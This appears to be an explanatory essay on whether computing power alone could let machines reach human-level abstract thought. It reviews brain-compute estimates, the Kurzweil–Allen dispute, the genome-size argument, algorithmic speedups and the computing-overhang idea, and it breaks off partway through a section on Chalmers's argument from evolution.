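# Is computing power enough for machines to reach human-level abstract thought? The debate of 2012 and what has happened since

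## What did people disagree about in 2012?

Around 2012, people who worked on artificial intelligence (AI) or wrote about its future disagreed about why computers could not think abstractly the way people do. Some blamed the hardware. They thought computers were much slower than the human brain, and that the rest would be fairly easy once engineers closed that gap. Others thought that nobody understood thinking well enough to write it down as a program, and that running the wrong program faster would not help. Many people held views in between.

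Between 2012 and 2026, researchers multiplied the computing power behind their best systems many times over, which was close to a direct test of whether computing power is enough. People tend to confuse the question of whether machines can now reason abstractly with the question of whether their progress came from computing power or new ideas. Someone can be impressed by the machines' reasoning and still credit new ideas for it.

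### Compute, algorithms and neural networks

*Compute*, short for computing power, can mean either the total amount of arithmetic a computer does or the rate at which it does it. The total is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers, such as 2.5 × 1.2. The rate is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a paper on AI and national power, treats the two as a stock and a flow and gives a worked example. A machine that does a quadrillion operations each second (10^15 FLOP/s) completes about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP in a day, which has 86,400 seconds. Writers who compared computers with brains usually meant the rate, while people who talk about what it takes to build a modern AI system usually mean the total.

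An *algorithm* is a definite list of steps for doing something. Someone looking for a name in an alphabetical directory of a million names can read from the top, which takes up to a million checks. Or they can check the middle name, see which half the name must be in, and keep halving that half in the same way, which takes about twenty. A computer using the first method would have to be about 50,000 times faster to keep up with one using the second. A better algorithm can therefore make up for much slower hardware, and faster hardware can sometimes make up for a worse algorithm. But in 2012 many people doubted that anyone had even a slow algorithm for abstract thought.

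A *neural network* is a program made of many simple units with adjustable connections between them. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe the units as nodes in layers, loosely inspired by biological neurons. Each connection has a strength, called its *weight*. Suppose a unit receives the numbers 3 and 2 through connections with weights 0.8 and −0.5. It computes 0.8 × 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 1.4, which takes three FLOP, and passes the result to the next layer after a small further step omitted here.

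*Training* means repeatedly adjusting the weights using examples. If the right output in that case was 2, the training procedure might raise the first weight from 0.8 to 0.9, which moves the output to 1.7, before moving on to the next example. The rule that the network ends up following is spread across the weights, and no programmer writes it down. The compute is used to repeat this small correction for millions of weights on millions of examples.

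### What machines could do by then

In February 2011 Watson, a machine built at IBM, beat two human champions at *Jeopardy!*, an American television quiz whose clues often use puns and roundabout phrasing. In *Is “Deep Learning” a Revolution in Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist at New York University, described Watson as a very complicated ensemble of techniques, from Bayesian inference (revising probabilities as evidence comes in) to deductive reasoning.

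Speech recognition had gone from a laboratory curiosity to a feature on telephones. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist who had worked in the field, compared prices in *One Half of an Argument* (Kurzweil, 2001), an essay for the website Edge. He recalled that in 1985, $5,000 bought a program that knew 1,000 words, could not follow continuous speech and needed three hours of training. By 2001, by his account, $50 bought one that knew 100,000 words and could follow continuous speech after five minutes of training. By 2012, Google was also testing self-driving cars on Californian roads, with a person at the wheel to take over.

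All of this was *narrow AI*, which means a system for one task or a few very similar ones. Watson could not drive and the cars could not answer quiz clues. Seeing was worse. The neuroscientists Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi, writing for *The Singularity* (2008), a special report of the engineers' magazine IEEE Spectrum, proposed showing a machine a picture and asking which objects were in it, how they lay in relation to each other and what was causing what. They thought no program came close, and they counted image understanding among the great unsolved problems of AI. (They meant this as a test for consciousness, which is another matter, but their judgement of the technology holds either way.)

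Neural networks were out of fashion. Deep learning means training networks with many layers, and Marcus (2018) recalls in *Deep Learning* that neither the term nor the approach was popular until work such as a 2012 image-recognition network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton revived the field.

### Four claims about computing power

Much of the argument went in circles because people ran together four claims about compute that can be true or false separately.

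The most modest claim is that more compute was *necessary* because the computers of the day were too slow to run the right program, whatever it turned out to be. John McCarthy, the computer scientist who gave artificial intelligence its name, disagreed. He thought that computers about thirty years old would have been fast enough if anyone had known how to program them. It is hard to say who was right, because nobody can measure how much computing power a program needs before it exists, and the brain was the only available guide.

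Compute is *sufficient in principle* if, with an unlimited supply of it, methods already known would yield human-level thought. The natural example is evolution, which made brains without understanding anything. A large enough computer could presumably repeat the process. *The Singularity, AI and IEEE* (2008), a blog post, draws on Eric Baum's book *What Is Thought?* to discuss this. Baum, a physicist turned computer scientist, noted that evolution has compressed a huge amount of information into our brains and genes, and that AI would somehow have to replicate this. The blogger added that even a very crude estimate of the computing evolution used makes the outlook bleak. So someone can believe that compute is sufficient in principle and still expect that no computer people actually build will be powerful enough.

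The *universality of computation* sounds similar but is a different idea. The Oxford physicist David Deutsch (2012), in an essay abridged from the magazine *Aeon*, argued from the laws of physics that some program on an ordinary computer could do whatever a brain does, given enough time and memory. It follows that a machine with *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), one that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do, must be possible. But people can know that such a program exists without knowing how to find it. Deutsch thought that nobody in 2012 was any better at programming an AGI than Alan Turing, the founder of computer science, would have been.

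Most of the disagreement was about whether computing power is *sufficient in practice*, meaning that once attainable hardware is fast enough, the missing ideas will soon follow or prove to be minor. Kurzweil held this kind of view. He agreed that enough hardware was "a necessary but not sufficient condition", but he expected scientists to supply the rest by studying the brain region by region, working out its methods and programming them into machines.

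Kurzweil's *The Singularity*, another piece for Edge from about the same time, gives separate forecasts for hardware and software. He expected that within about twenty years a thousand dollars would buy the brain's computing rate, which he put at 20 million billion calculations per second. He expected complete mathematical models of the brain's regions to take up to thirty years, though possibly much less. If they took the full thirty, the hardware would be ready about a decade before anyone fully knew what to run on it. He granted that a machine without the software would be just "an extremely fast calculator".

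The remaining claim is that *hardware alone is enough*, meaning that real machines could reach human-level abstract thought with programs of the kind already in use and no new ideas. It is surprisingly hard to find a prominent writer of the period who held this view. Critics did attribute it, or something near it, to Kurzweil. Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, had described him as relying on a software *deus ex machina*, meaning that somebody would figure out the software in some unspecified way. Kurzweil protested that Lanier had not mentioned his "specific and detailed scenario". Kurzweil had also estimated that the computing power a dollar buys doubled about every year, while programmers' productivity doubled about every six years. Over twenty years, that is a factor of roughly a million for hardware and roughly ten for programming, which suggests that he did not think progress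 in one was the same as progress in the other.

Critics continued to treat Kurzweil's argument as one mainly about hardware after he had conceded that software was needed too. *Singularity review repost* (2012), a book review that the blog Crooked Timber ran again in August 2012, presents Moore's Law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) as the key to his whole argument, a few lines after describing that argument as one about progress in both microelectronics and software. When Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, attacked Kurzweil's forecast in 2011, he started from the premise that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, according to a summary by the research group AI Impacts, *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*. Kurzweil had conceded this a decade earlier. In his reply, *Don't Underestimate the Singularity* (2011), he lists "software is stuck in the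 mud" among the old objections that he had written a book to answer.

The critics had some grounds for their view. Kurzweil showed his audiences dozens of exponential graphs, and his confidence about the software also rested on exponential trends, since he expected the speed and cost-effectiveness of brain scanning to double every year. It is fair to suspect that the entire problem is getting from a sharp picture of the brain to a theory of how it thinks, and that no graph covers that step. This is a reason to doubt that computing power would be enough in practice, but it does not show that Kurzweil thought no ideas were missing.

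### What "abstract thought" meant

The participants did not all have the same ability in mind. Marcus meant a grasp of relations. He wrote in 2012 that deep learning would probably have trouble acquiring ideas like "sibling" or "identical to". Neither relation can be defined by how things look. Two people are siblings if they share a parent, whether or not they look alike, and this is true even of people one has never met. "Identical to" is even more abstract, since it applies to numbers, chairs and tunes.

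Marcus (2018), in *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols*, compares such relations with algebra. Someone who has learned x = y + 2 can substitute any number for y, including numbers that never came up in a lesson. Marcus had argued since 2001 that the human mind depends on such operations, and that neural networks without a mechanism for them need large samples just to approximate a rule that a person can apply to anything. His other example is inference. Someone told that plonk implies queegle, and that queegle is false, knows immediately that plonk is false too, without knowing what either word means.

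Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist who had spent decades on analogy, liked puzzles with strings of letters. If abc changes to abd, what should the same change do to ijk? Most people answer ijl. The puzzle is harder with xyz because nothing comes after z. The solver has to decide what "the same change" was, and reasonable people give different answers. The hard part is finding the right level at which two situations match, and more facts about the alphabet don't help with that.

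Deutsch asked for more than either. He wrote that only a brain can understand why there are infinitely many prime numbers, or that an apple falls because space-time is curved. He argued that people are different because they create new explanations, by guessing and then criticising their guesses. He contrasted this with gorillas, which can pick up useful behaviour from one another without understanding what it is for.

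A machine might well manage one of these things and fail at another. An examiner can mark a quiz about siblings in an afternoon, but it is not obvious how anyone would test for the power to create explanations, except by waiting for the machine to produce a good one. Their common core can still serve as a working definition: abstract thought is finding and using a relation, rule or explanation that holds beyond the examples from which one learned it. Whether a machine can do this is a separate question from whether it is conscious, though consciousness kept coming up in the debate and the IEEE Spectrum special report is largely about it.

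### Who was arguing

The most visible group wrote about the *singularity*, a point at which machine intelligence passes ours and change becomes too fast for people to follow. Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer, set out the idea in a 1993 essay and expected superhuman machines between 2005 and 2030 (recounted in Markoff, 2016). Kurzweil (2005), in *So what is the singularity?*, predicted that machines would match the range and subtlety of human intelligence within a quarter of a century. These writers wanted to explain the long acceleration of technology. They treated thinking machines as a consequence of it, which is perhaps why readers paid less attention to how the machines would think than to the predicted dates.

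The AGI community was much smaller. Its members, of whom Ben Goertzel was the best-known organiser, wanted to build a general thinking machine and to explain why the rest of the field had stopped trying. Hence the name: people had come to use "AI" for search engines and game players, so the G had to go in to recover the original meaning. (Deutsch, who shared the goal, thought that the new label mostly helped the field to explain away its failures.)

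Mainstream machine-learning researchers were trying to write programs that made fewer errors on well-defined tasks, and most of them stayed out of arguments about human-level thought. The few researchers who still believed in neural networks were part of this group. As late as 2016, Markoff reported that most AI researchers still discounted the idea of an "intelligence explosion".

Cognitive scientists such as Marcus, by contrast, wanted to know how people learn language and reason, and they judged a program by whether it could do what people do. Some neuroscientists also took part, generally to say that it would be a long time before anyone understood how the brain works. One of them, Wolf Singer of the Max Planck Institute for Brain Research, said in the IEEE Spectrum report that his field was only beginning to understand how neural processes produce higher cognition. Kurzweil's plan depended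 on that understanding.

The philosophers also took part in the debate, along with Deutsch, a physicist who thought the whole problem belonged to philosophy. He wanted to explain why six decades of work had, in his opinion, produced no progress towards AGI. Like Kurzweil and most of the engineers, he assumed that a computer with the right program would think.

The philosopher John Searle held that running a program is never enough to make a mind. He considered the idea of the mind as a program a metaphor, like the comparisons to steam engines and telegraphs in earlier centuries. Deutsch replied that universality follows from known physics and is not a metaphor. The physicist Roger Penrose conjectured that consciousness depends on an undiscovered quantum theory of gravity, in which case an ordinary computer would not be enough. Koch answered that there is no compelling evidence that brains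 exploit any special feature of quantum mechanics. Neither objection depends on computer speed, so faster computers could not have settled either one.

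## Would the software follow once the hardware matched the brain?

The claim that computers were too slow to think depends on a figure for the speed of a brain. Brains do not do arithmetic on decimal numbers, so writers estimated how fast a computer would have to be to do a brain's work. Their estimates differ greatly, mostly because they disagreed about which details of the brain matter.

### How fast is a brain?

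Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, started with the eye. The retina, a sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eyeball, picks out edges and movement at about a million points, roughly ten times a second. Robot vision programs do a similar job, so he could use them as a conversion rate. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, put the cost at about 100 computer instructions per point:

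1,000,000 points × 100 instructions × 10 times a second = 10^9 instructions a second

The whole brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10^14 instructions a second. (An instruction is not exactly a FLOP, but the difference is small beside the other uncertainties.)

The multiplier of 100,000 is shaky. By Moravec's own numbers, the retina has about 100 million neurons and the brain about 100 billion, so scaling by neuron count instead of size would give a multiplier of only 1,000 and a result of 10^12. Moravec recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that he once scaled by neuron count himself and got 10^13. Neurons in the cortex have many more connections than neurons in the retina, which supports the larger multiplier, but this argument relies on a guess about what determines how much computing it takes to imitate a neuron.

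Moravec's estimate of the hardware needed to match the brain depended on a guess about the software. His figure works out at 1,000 instructions a second for each neuron, which he admitted is probably too few to simulate a real one. He assumed very efficient programs that imitate what groups of about a thousand neurons achieve together. Such programs existed for detecting edges, but nobody had one for abstract thought.

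In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, a paper of the same year, Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, worked at the equivalent of 3 × 10^12 instructions a second, about a thirtieth of that estimate. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. The check is weak because nobody had measured how much Kasparov could apply. If Deep Blue had been ten times faster, the same reasoning would have required a third of his brainpower, which would also have sounded plausible.

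Kurzweil counted connections. Signals in the brain travel about ten million times more slowly than in electronics, by his account, but every connection works at once, and Kurzweil put the number of connections at a hundred trillion (10^14). He allowed each of them 200 calculations a second:

10^14 connections × 200 calculations a second = 2 × 10^16 calculations a second

This is the figure of 20 million billion that he used in his forecasts. In his 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, he rounded it to 10^16 for a machine that performs the same functions as the brain's regions, and estimated about 10^19 for one that copies a particular person's brain in detail.

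A neuron can fire 200 times a second, but most rarely fire that fast. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith reviewed all these methods for the foundation Open Philanthropy in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). He used the average firing rate, between once every ten seconds and once a second. He multiplied this by 10^14 to 10^15 synapses (the junctions between neurons) and allowed 1 to 100 FLOP for each signal that reaches a synapse. This gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Kurzweil's 200 calculations a second for each synapse is at least 200 times Carlsmith's firing rate.

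Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and looked for other constraints. One comes from Landauer's principle in physics, which sets the minimum energy for erasing a bit at about 3 × 10^-21 joules at body temperature. The brain runs on roughly 20 watts, so it cannot erase more than about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. If each FLOP requires at least one erasure, the brain's FLOP/s cannot exceed that number either. He did not consider the argument conclusive. He gave little weight to scaling up from the retina, since the rest of the brain may work differently, and noted that recent neural-network models of retinal neurons suggested higher numbers than Moravec's.

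Overall, Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as a brain, and put the chance that it takes more than 10^21 below 10%. He asked readers not to put much weight on these numbers. They assume the right software, which he said "may be very hard to create". An efficient program that works differently from any brain might need less computing power than these estimates.

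In their *Whole Brain Emulation* roadmap (2008), Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of Oxford University examined what it would take to scan one person's brain and run the copy on a computer. They listed eleven levels of detail, and the computing power needed rises steeply from one to the next. Treating whole populations of neurons as units would take about 10^15 FLOP/s. Simulating each neuron as a simple device that fires or stays silent would take 10^18, following the electrical currents through each neuron's branches 10^22, and tracking single molecules 10^43. Most of the experts at their workshop expected a working copy to need a level of detail between simple firing neurons, at 10^18, and a model that also follows the chemistry of metabolism, at about 10^25.

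### The fastest computers of 2012

In June 2012 Sequoia, an IBM machine at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, became the fastest computer in the world, at 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s on the standard test. Titan, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, overtook it in November with 1.8 × 10^16. Whether either machine matched the brain depends on which estimate of the brain's computing power is used.

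| Estimate | What it counts | Operations per second | Sequoia's speed as a multiple of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | Retina programs, scaled up by size | 10^14 | 160 |
| Carlsmith | Best single guess | 10^15 | 16 |
| Kurzweil | Connections × 200 a second | 2 × 10^16 | 0.8 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | Firing of every neuron | 10^18 | 0.016 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | Electrical currents within neurons | 10^22 | 0.0000016 |

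Sequoia also exceeded Moravec's estimate of the brain's memory. He had allowed one byte for each of 10^14 synapses, and Sequoia had about sixteen times that. So if Moravec was roughly right, a machine in California had the speed of 160 brains in 2012 but still could not think. This counts heavily against the idea that hardware alone is enough.

This counts for less against Moravec's own view. He already considered the supercomputers of 1998 "within striking distance" of the brain, but he did not expect anyone to use them for AI, because machines that cost tens of millions of dollars were too valuable for running physical simulations to be spared. AI would have to wait for computers its researchers could afford, and he predicted that cheap machines would be powerful enough in the 2020s. He thought the software would keep up because, by his account, it always had. From the 1970s until about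 1990, his field worked with machines that did about a million instructions a second. Computers got much cheaper in that time, but the ones on researchers' desks did not get faster. In the 1990s they became up to a hundred times faster, and robots began to do things they had failed at before, such as driving long distances at speed.

This argument that software follows hardware has merit, because a good program is hard to discover if every attempt takes a month to run. But the evidence is one roboticist's history of his own field, and vision and steering methods improved over the same years as the processors. The evidence also concerns skills that animals share with people, so it gives little reason to expect the same for abstract thought.

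In November 2012 a team at IBM led by Dharmendra Modha reported simulating 530 billion neurons and 137 trillion synapses on Sequoia. That is about six times as many neurons as a person has, and roughly the number of synapses in Moravec's estimate. The simulation consisted of about two billion copies of a small circuit that IBM was designing for a new kind of chip. Each copy had 256 very simple neurons and a grid of 256 × 256 possible connections. The team loosely modelled the long-distance wiring on maps of the macaque monkey's brain. The simulation ran 1,542 times slower than real time, so one second of activity took nearly 26 minutes.

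The team showed that it could run a network of this size, which was useful for designing chips. But the wiring between individual neurons did not come from an actual brain, and the team reported no task that the network could perform. IBM itself said that this was not a biologically realistic simulation of the human brain. If anything, the exercise made the gap between hardware and software clearer, since the team had matched the number of parts in the brain but did not know what to make them do.

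The slowness is harder to interpret. Running this program in real time on similar machines would take something like 2.5 × 10^19 FLOP/s, which is above Carlsmith's whole range. But moving data can slow a simulation more than arithmetic does, and Carlsmith suspected that FLOP/s are often not the bottleneck in brain modelling. He mentions a simulation by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, whose computers could not store the 10,000 terabytes needed for the strengths of all the synapses, so Izhikevich had to regenerate the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step.

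A program that learns also has to be trained before it can be used, and training can take vastly more computing than running the finished program. Carlsmith's example is an image-recognition network that needs about 10^10 FLOP to classify a picture but took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as many. Moravec partly anticipated this in 1998, when he expected big computers "at the factory" to do the learning and manufacturers to copy the results into robots with modest processors. Most forecasts that compared a computer with a brain left out the computing needed for training.

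### Allen and Greaves's complexity brake

In October 2011 Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves published "The Singularity Isn't Near" in MIT Technology Review. They were willing to assume that hardware would keep improving, but they doubted that anyone would know what software to run on it by 2045, Kurzweil's date for the singularity.

AI Impacts reconstructs the argument as having three ways to get the software: understand the brain scientifically, duplicate a brain, or build something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought that none would succeed in time. They argued that understanding comes irregularly, through insights that nobody can schedule, and gets harder as it proceeds. They called this the *complexity brake*. In a passage that The Dish reprinted in *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they wrote that the more scientists learn about the brain, the more they find there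 is to know, and the more often they have to revise their earlier understanding. They conceded that this must stop one day, because the brain has a finite number of neurons and obeys the laws of physics, but they did not expect it to stop soon.

Lincoln Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, argued on 13 October that people could duplicate a brain without understanding it, because scanning lets them model and simulate systems they do not understand. Allen and Greaves had an answer to this in their article, quoted in Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*. A complete diagram of a bird's anatomy, they wrote, is not enough to simulate its flight, because "we also need to know how everything functions together".

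The analogy is right that a simulation needs rules for how each part behaves, which a scan of dead tissue doesn't supply, but a simulation doesn't need a theory of the whole. An engineer who knew exactly how feathers, muscles and air behave could simulate a flying bird without any theory of flight, given enough computing power. So duplicating a brain requires a good science of neurons, which is less demanding than a science of cognition, though nobody had one in 2011. It would also require a computer fast enough to simulate the brain at whichever of Sandberg and Bostrom's levels turned out to matter.

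Allen and Greaves's firmest claim was that people cannot create the software for a singularity without "a scientifically deep understanding of cognition", as quoted in *Existential risk from AI*, a set of notes on the literature. They said programs lacked everyday common sense, for example. People who hear about a tightrope walker infer that she has excellent balance, but no program of the time did this reliably. A commenter in the forum discussion *Why the singularity is hard and won’t be happening on schedule* replied that they were too focused on replicating human intelligence. The commenter still accepted their example as a good test, and suspected that human-level AI would not be far off by the time a program could make that inference.

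They gave little evidence for the brake. AI Impacts points out that the article doesn't measure how fast brain science or AI was advancing, so it is hard to tell whether slow progress, even with a long way to go, would miss a particular date. Later experience in neuroscience does support the idea of a brake. In *Neuroscience's Existential Crisis*, published in Nautilus, a neuroscientist says technology has made huge datasets easy to collect, but doubts that understanding has kept pace.

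But the brake matters only if progress in AI depends on a science of the mind. The neural networks that came to dominate AI after 2012 were developed without one. Their designers took a loose idea from biology and very little else. The science historian Matthew Cobb says in Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) that nervous systems are nothing like these networks. So Allen and Greaves were probably right that the brain would stay mysterious, and wrong to expect this to delay the machines so much. Of the three routes they described, researchers took the one they had given the least attention, building from scratch. Kurzweil had bet on the first route, so AI didn't follow his plan either.

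### Kurzweil's law

*Kurzweil Responds*, dated 19 October 2011, opens with Kurzweil's complaint that Allen had apparently not read his book and cited only an essay from 2001. In that essay, *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil used the title phrase for his claim that technology advances at least exponentially because of positive feedback, in which each stage of progress produces better methods that people use to produce the next. He forecast that the twenty-first century would bring 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate.

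Kurzweil told ACM Ubiquity (2006) that information technology was doubling in power every year and would become a billion times more powerful in 25 years. Twenty-five doublings give only about a 34-million-fold increase, and a billionfold increase takes thirty. The remaining factor of thirty depends on the doublings speeding up, as Kurzweil believed they would.

Allen and Greaves objected that Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns is not a law of nature but a description of how fast technology improved in the past, which may not continue to hold. Kurzweil replied that a gas behaves very predictably even though nobody can predict the path of one molecule, and he thought that the work of thousands of competing inventors adds up to a smooth curve in the same way. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because physicists can derive the behaviour of a gas from the mechanics of its molecules,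 but no one has derived Kurzweil's curve from the behaviour of inventors. The evidence that the curve will continue is therefore just the past trend.

Critics also suspected Kurzweil of choosing curves that suited his argument. *Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'*, a forum discussion, mentions this as a common complaint, though one reader there asked for three examples before accepting it. One example was the speed record for a manned aircraft, which dated from 1976. A commenter there answered that engineers could probably build a faster passenger plane but there would be no market for it, and that satellites had taken over the work of the fastest spy planes. This is a fair defence of the engineers, but it does less to support the law, which would then hold only as long as somebody wants to pay for the next doubling.

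Kurzweil's hardware prediction was the strongest part of his case, and he had thought about how it might fail. He expected transistors to stop shrinking when they were a few atoms wide, and chip makers to carry on by building in three dimensions. His case was weak where he extended the prediction to knowledge. In his reply he compared brain science with the Human Genome Project, which had sequenced about one per cent of the genome halfway through its schedule. Sceptics called it a failure, but the pace was doubling every year, and seven doublings take one per cent past a hundred. This reasoning works for sequencing because geneticists knew how many letters were left. Nobody knows what percentage of cognition neuroscientists have understood, so we can't say how many doublings remain, or even what would be doubling.

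Kurzweil also thought Allen had mistaken his plan for a bottom-up simulation of the brain, built without knowing what its parts are for. To build an artificial pancreas, he wrote, it is enough to understand one islet cell (the kind that releases insulin) and what such cells do together, without modelling every structure in every cell. He expected the same approach to work for the brain because its structures repeat. By his count, the cortex contains about a billion pattern recognisers of similar design, and the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, repeats its own circuit billions of times.

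This argument has some merit, since anatomists do find broadly similar circuits across the cortex. But people already knew that a pancreas controls blood sugar, so an engineer could check whether a replacement did the same. Nobody had a comparable description of what a patch of cortex contributes to a thought about prime numbers. Repetition reduces the number of different parts that scientists have to study, but they still have to work out how a billion copies of a part add up to reasoning.

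### How much design fits in a genome?

Kurzweil also argued that the brain's design must be simple enough to work out. The human genome has about three billion letters, each worth two bits, which comes to roughly 800 million bytes. Much of it repeats, and he estimated that lossless compression would reduce it to about 50 million bytes. Half of that might concern the brain, which leaves 25 million bytes, or about a million lines of program code. Terry Sejnowski, a computational neurobiologist at the Salk Institute, agreed that a million lines might be enough to simulate a brain.

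In his 2001 essay *One Half an Argument*, Kurzweil estimated that a list of all the brain's connections would be a million times larger than the information in the genome. The genome therefore cannot contain such a list and has to work more like a set of growth rules, which start with a good deal of randomness and let the brain organise itself. Moravec had similarly concluded that the brain consists largely of regular structures that learning then trims.

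No practical compression program shrinks the genome to Kurzweil's 50 million bytes. Repeated stretches of DNA have picked up different mutations over time, so programs that preserve every letter still need several hundred million bytes. But comparisons between mammals suggest that natural selection preserves less than a tenth of the human genome, which would be something over 60 million bytes. Kurzweil's number may therefore be about right, though his reason for it was wrong.

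PZ Myers, a developmental biologist, raised a more basic objection in *Ray Kurzweil does not understand brain* (2010). He wrote that the genome does not encode the brain's design. It holds molecular tools, with bits of logic that govern when cells use them. The brain takes shape as cells respond to one another and to their surroundings, and biologists understood only a tiny fraction of those interactions. Kurzweil replied that he had never proposed to read the brain's design off the genome. According to SkepticBlog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010), both men accepted that reverse-engineering the brain requires examining it, but they disagreed about whether the size of the genome indicates how complex the brain is.

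Myers said it doesn't. In a second post, *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain* (2010), he compared the genome to an Intel processor. You can't work out how little information it takes to create all the operating systems and games that run on the chip by counting its transistors, because other people add that information later.

This analogy is a rather weak objection to Kurzweil. Games come to a processor from outside, as language and school come to a child. Kurzweil agreed that learning adds a great deal of information, but he was talking about the design that exists before learning. Myers's point about development is a stronger objection. A short text can produce an elaborate result if an elaborate machine reads it, and the machine here is a living cell, whose proteins fold and stick together in ways that the DNA does not specify. An engineer who wanted to use the short description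 would need either a cell or a good simulation of one. In an ordinary programming language, the same design might be much longer than a million lines.

A short answer can still be hard to find. A lock code may be only ten digits long, but a thief may have to try ten billion combinations to find it. Evolution took a very long time to arrive at those 25 million bytes, and whether computers could repeat that search is a separate question. The genome argument makes it implausible that the mind is an endless pile of unrelated tricks, but it doesn't show when somebody will work out the design, which is what Allen and Kurzweil were arguing about.

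Gerald Edelman, a Nobel laureate in medicine, says in IEEE Spectrum's *The Consciousness Conundrum* that singularity writers vastly underestimate the brain's complexity, since every brain is unique and constantly changes with experience. This is a serious problem for copying a particular person, but a less serious one for building a machine that thinks, because such a machine could have experiences of its own.

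### Grötschel's 43 million

To show that software improves too, Kurzweil quoted an example from a 2010 report to the US president. It came from Martin Grötschel, a mathematician in Berlin who worked on optimisation. A standard production planning problem, the kind a factory solves to decide what to make and when, would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and methods of 1988, but took about a minute in 2003.

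Eighty-two years is about 43 million minutes, so the problem could be solved about 43 million times faster. Grötschel credited a factor of about 1,000 to faster processors and about 43,000 to better algorithms. Over fifteen years, that means the speed gained from hardware doubled every year and a half, and the speed gained from algorithms doubled roughly every year.

Kurzweil's example answers the charge that software was stuck. But it also weakens the view that progress comes mainly from hardware, since better methods contributed 43 times as much as faster processors did. It seems hard to reconcile with Kurzweil's own claim that programmers' productivity doubles every six years, though a programmer who writes code no faster than before may still write a much better method.

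The example of a 43,000-fold improvement does not address Allen's main point. Mathematicians had known how to solve this type of problem since the 1940s, when George Dantzig devised the simplex method. They could state exactly what counted as a solution, and they spent the following decades finding it faster. For abstract thought, there was no existing method to speed up.

Grötschel's example was also a favourable case. Katja Grace, a researcher who surveyed algorithms in six areas in 2013, found that better algorithms had typically contributed roughly 50 to 100 percent as much as hardware. The division into a factor of 1,000 from hardware and 43,000 from algorithms also depends on the size of the problem. Searching a directory by repeated halving is about 50,000 times faster than reading from the top when there are a million names, but only about 100 times faster when there are a thousand.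 Better algorithms help more on big problems, and people attempt big problems once they have fast machines. Some of the improvements Grötschel credited to algorithms would therefore have helped much less on slower computers.

### If the ideas come late

Suppose Allen was right and the software takes much longer than the hardware. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, then at the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with the risks of advanced AI, considered this case in "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import" (2012). Computers would keep getting cheaper and faster while researchers searched for the missing ideas. By the time someone found them, the world would have far more computing power than one artificial mind needs. Muehlhauser and Salamon called this surplus a *computing overhang*. Others call it a hardware overhang, and LessWrong's *Computing Overhang* page still cites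 their chapter.

If a human-level program needs 10^14 operations a second, as Moravec thought, Sequoia could have run about 160 copies at human speed, or perhaps one copy at 160 times human speed if the work divides up well. If the idea arrives ten years later and hardware has doubled in power every year, a machine of the same price could run about 160,000 copies. Muehlhauser and Salamon expected that digital minds could soon outnumber people and might think thousands or millions of times faster. Foresight Institute's *Early retirement how soon*, which used Moravec's figures, had raised the same possibility, that the "secret sauce" of AI might arrive suddenly when the power to run a human mind was already cheap.

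Muehlhauser and Salamon argued that if ideas were the bottleneck, a longer wait for AI might end in a more sudden change, because only the number of computers its owners could get would then limit the new program. Most people who said that ideas were the bottleneck took it as a reason to relax about AI. If hardware were the bottleneck, progress would be slow and visible, and early thinking machines would be expensive and few.

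The size of the overhang is as uncertain as the brain estimates it depends on. If running a mind takes the 10^18 FLOP/s that Sandberg and Bostrom gave for simulating every neuron's firing, Sequoia could have run one at about a sixtieth of human speed, so there was no surplus in 2012. But training can produce a surplus even if software doesn't lag behind hardware, because the enormous computer used to train a system can then run a great many copies of it.

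A large overhang may also be unlikely, because researchers with a thousand times more computing power can run more experiments and try clumsy programs that used to be too slow. They would probably stumble on something that worked, however wastefully, well before the surplus grew to its full size. A large overhang would build up only if extra computing power did very little to help them find the missing idea.

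## Could enough computing power replace insight altogether?

If a computer could search through possible programs until one of them could think, nobody would need to understand thinking first. One argument that this would work is based on evolution, and another on a mathematical recipe for learning any pattern that a program can generate. Both make a fairly good case that computing power is enough in principle, but the search would need far more of it than any real machine has.

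### The argument from evolution

In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers gave the evolutionary argument in two premises. The first is that evolution produced human-level intelligence mechanically. The second is that if evolution could do that, people can probably do it too, within centuries. Evolution has no foresight, so engineers, who have some, should be able to do it much faster.

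Chalmers thought this was only a reasonable first case, since an opponent could reply that evolution needed an enormous amount of luck, or a history too complicated for anyone to reproduce. He also wrote that the biggest bottleneck was software rather than hardware, and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms.

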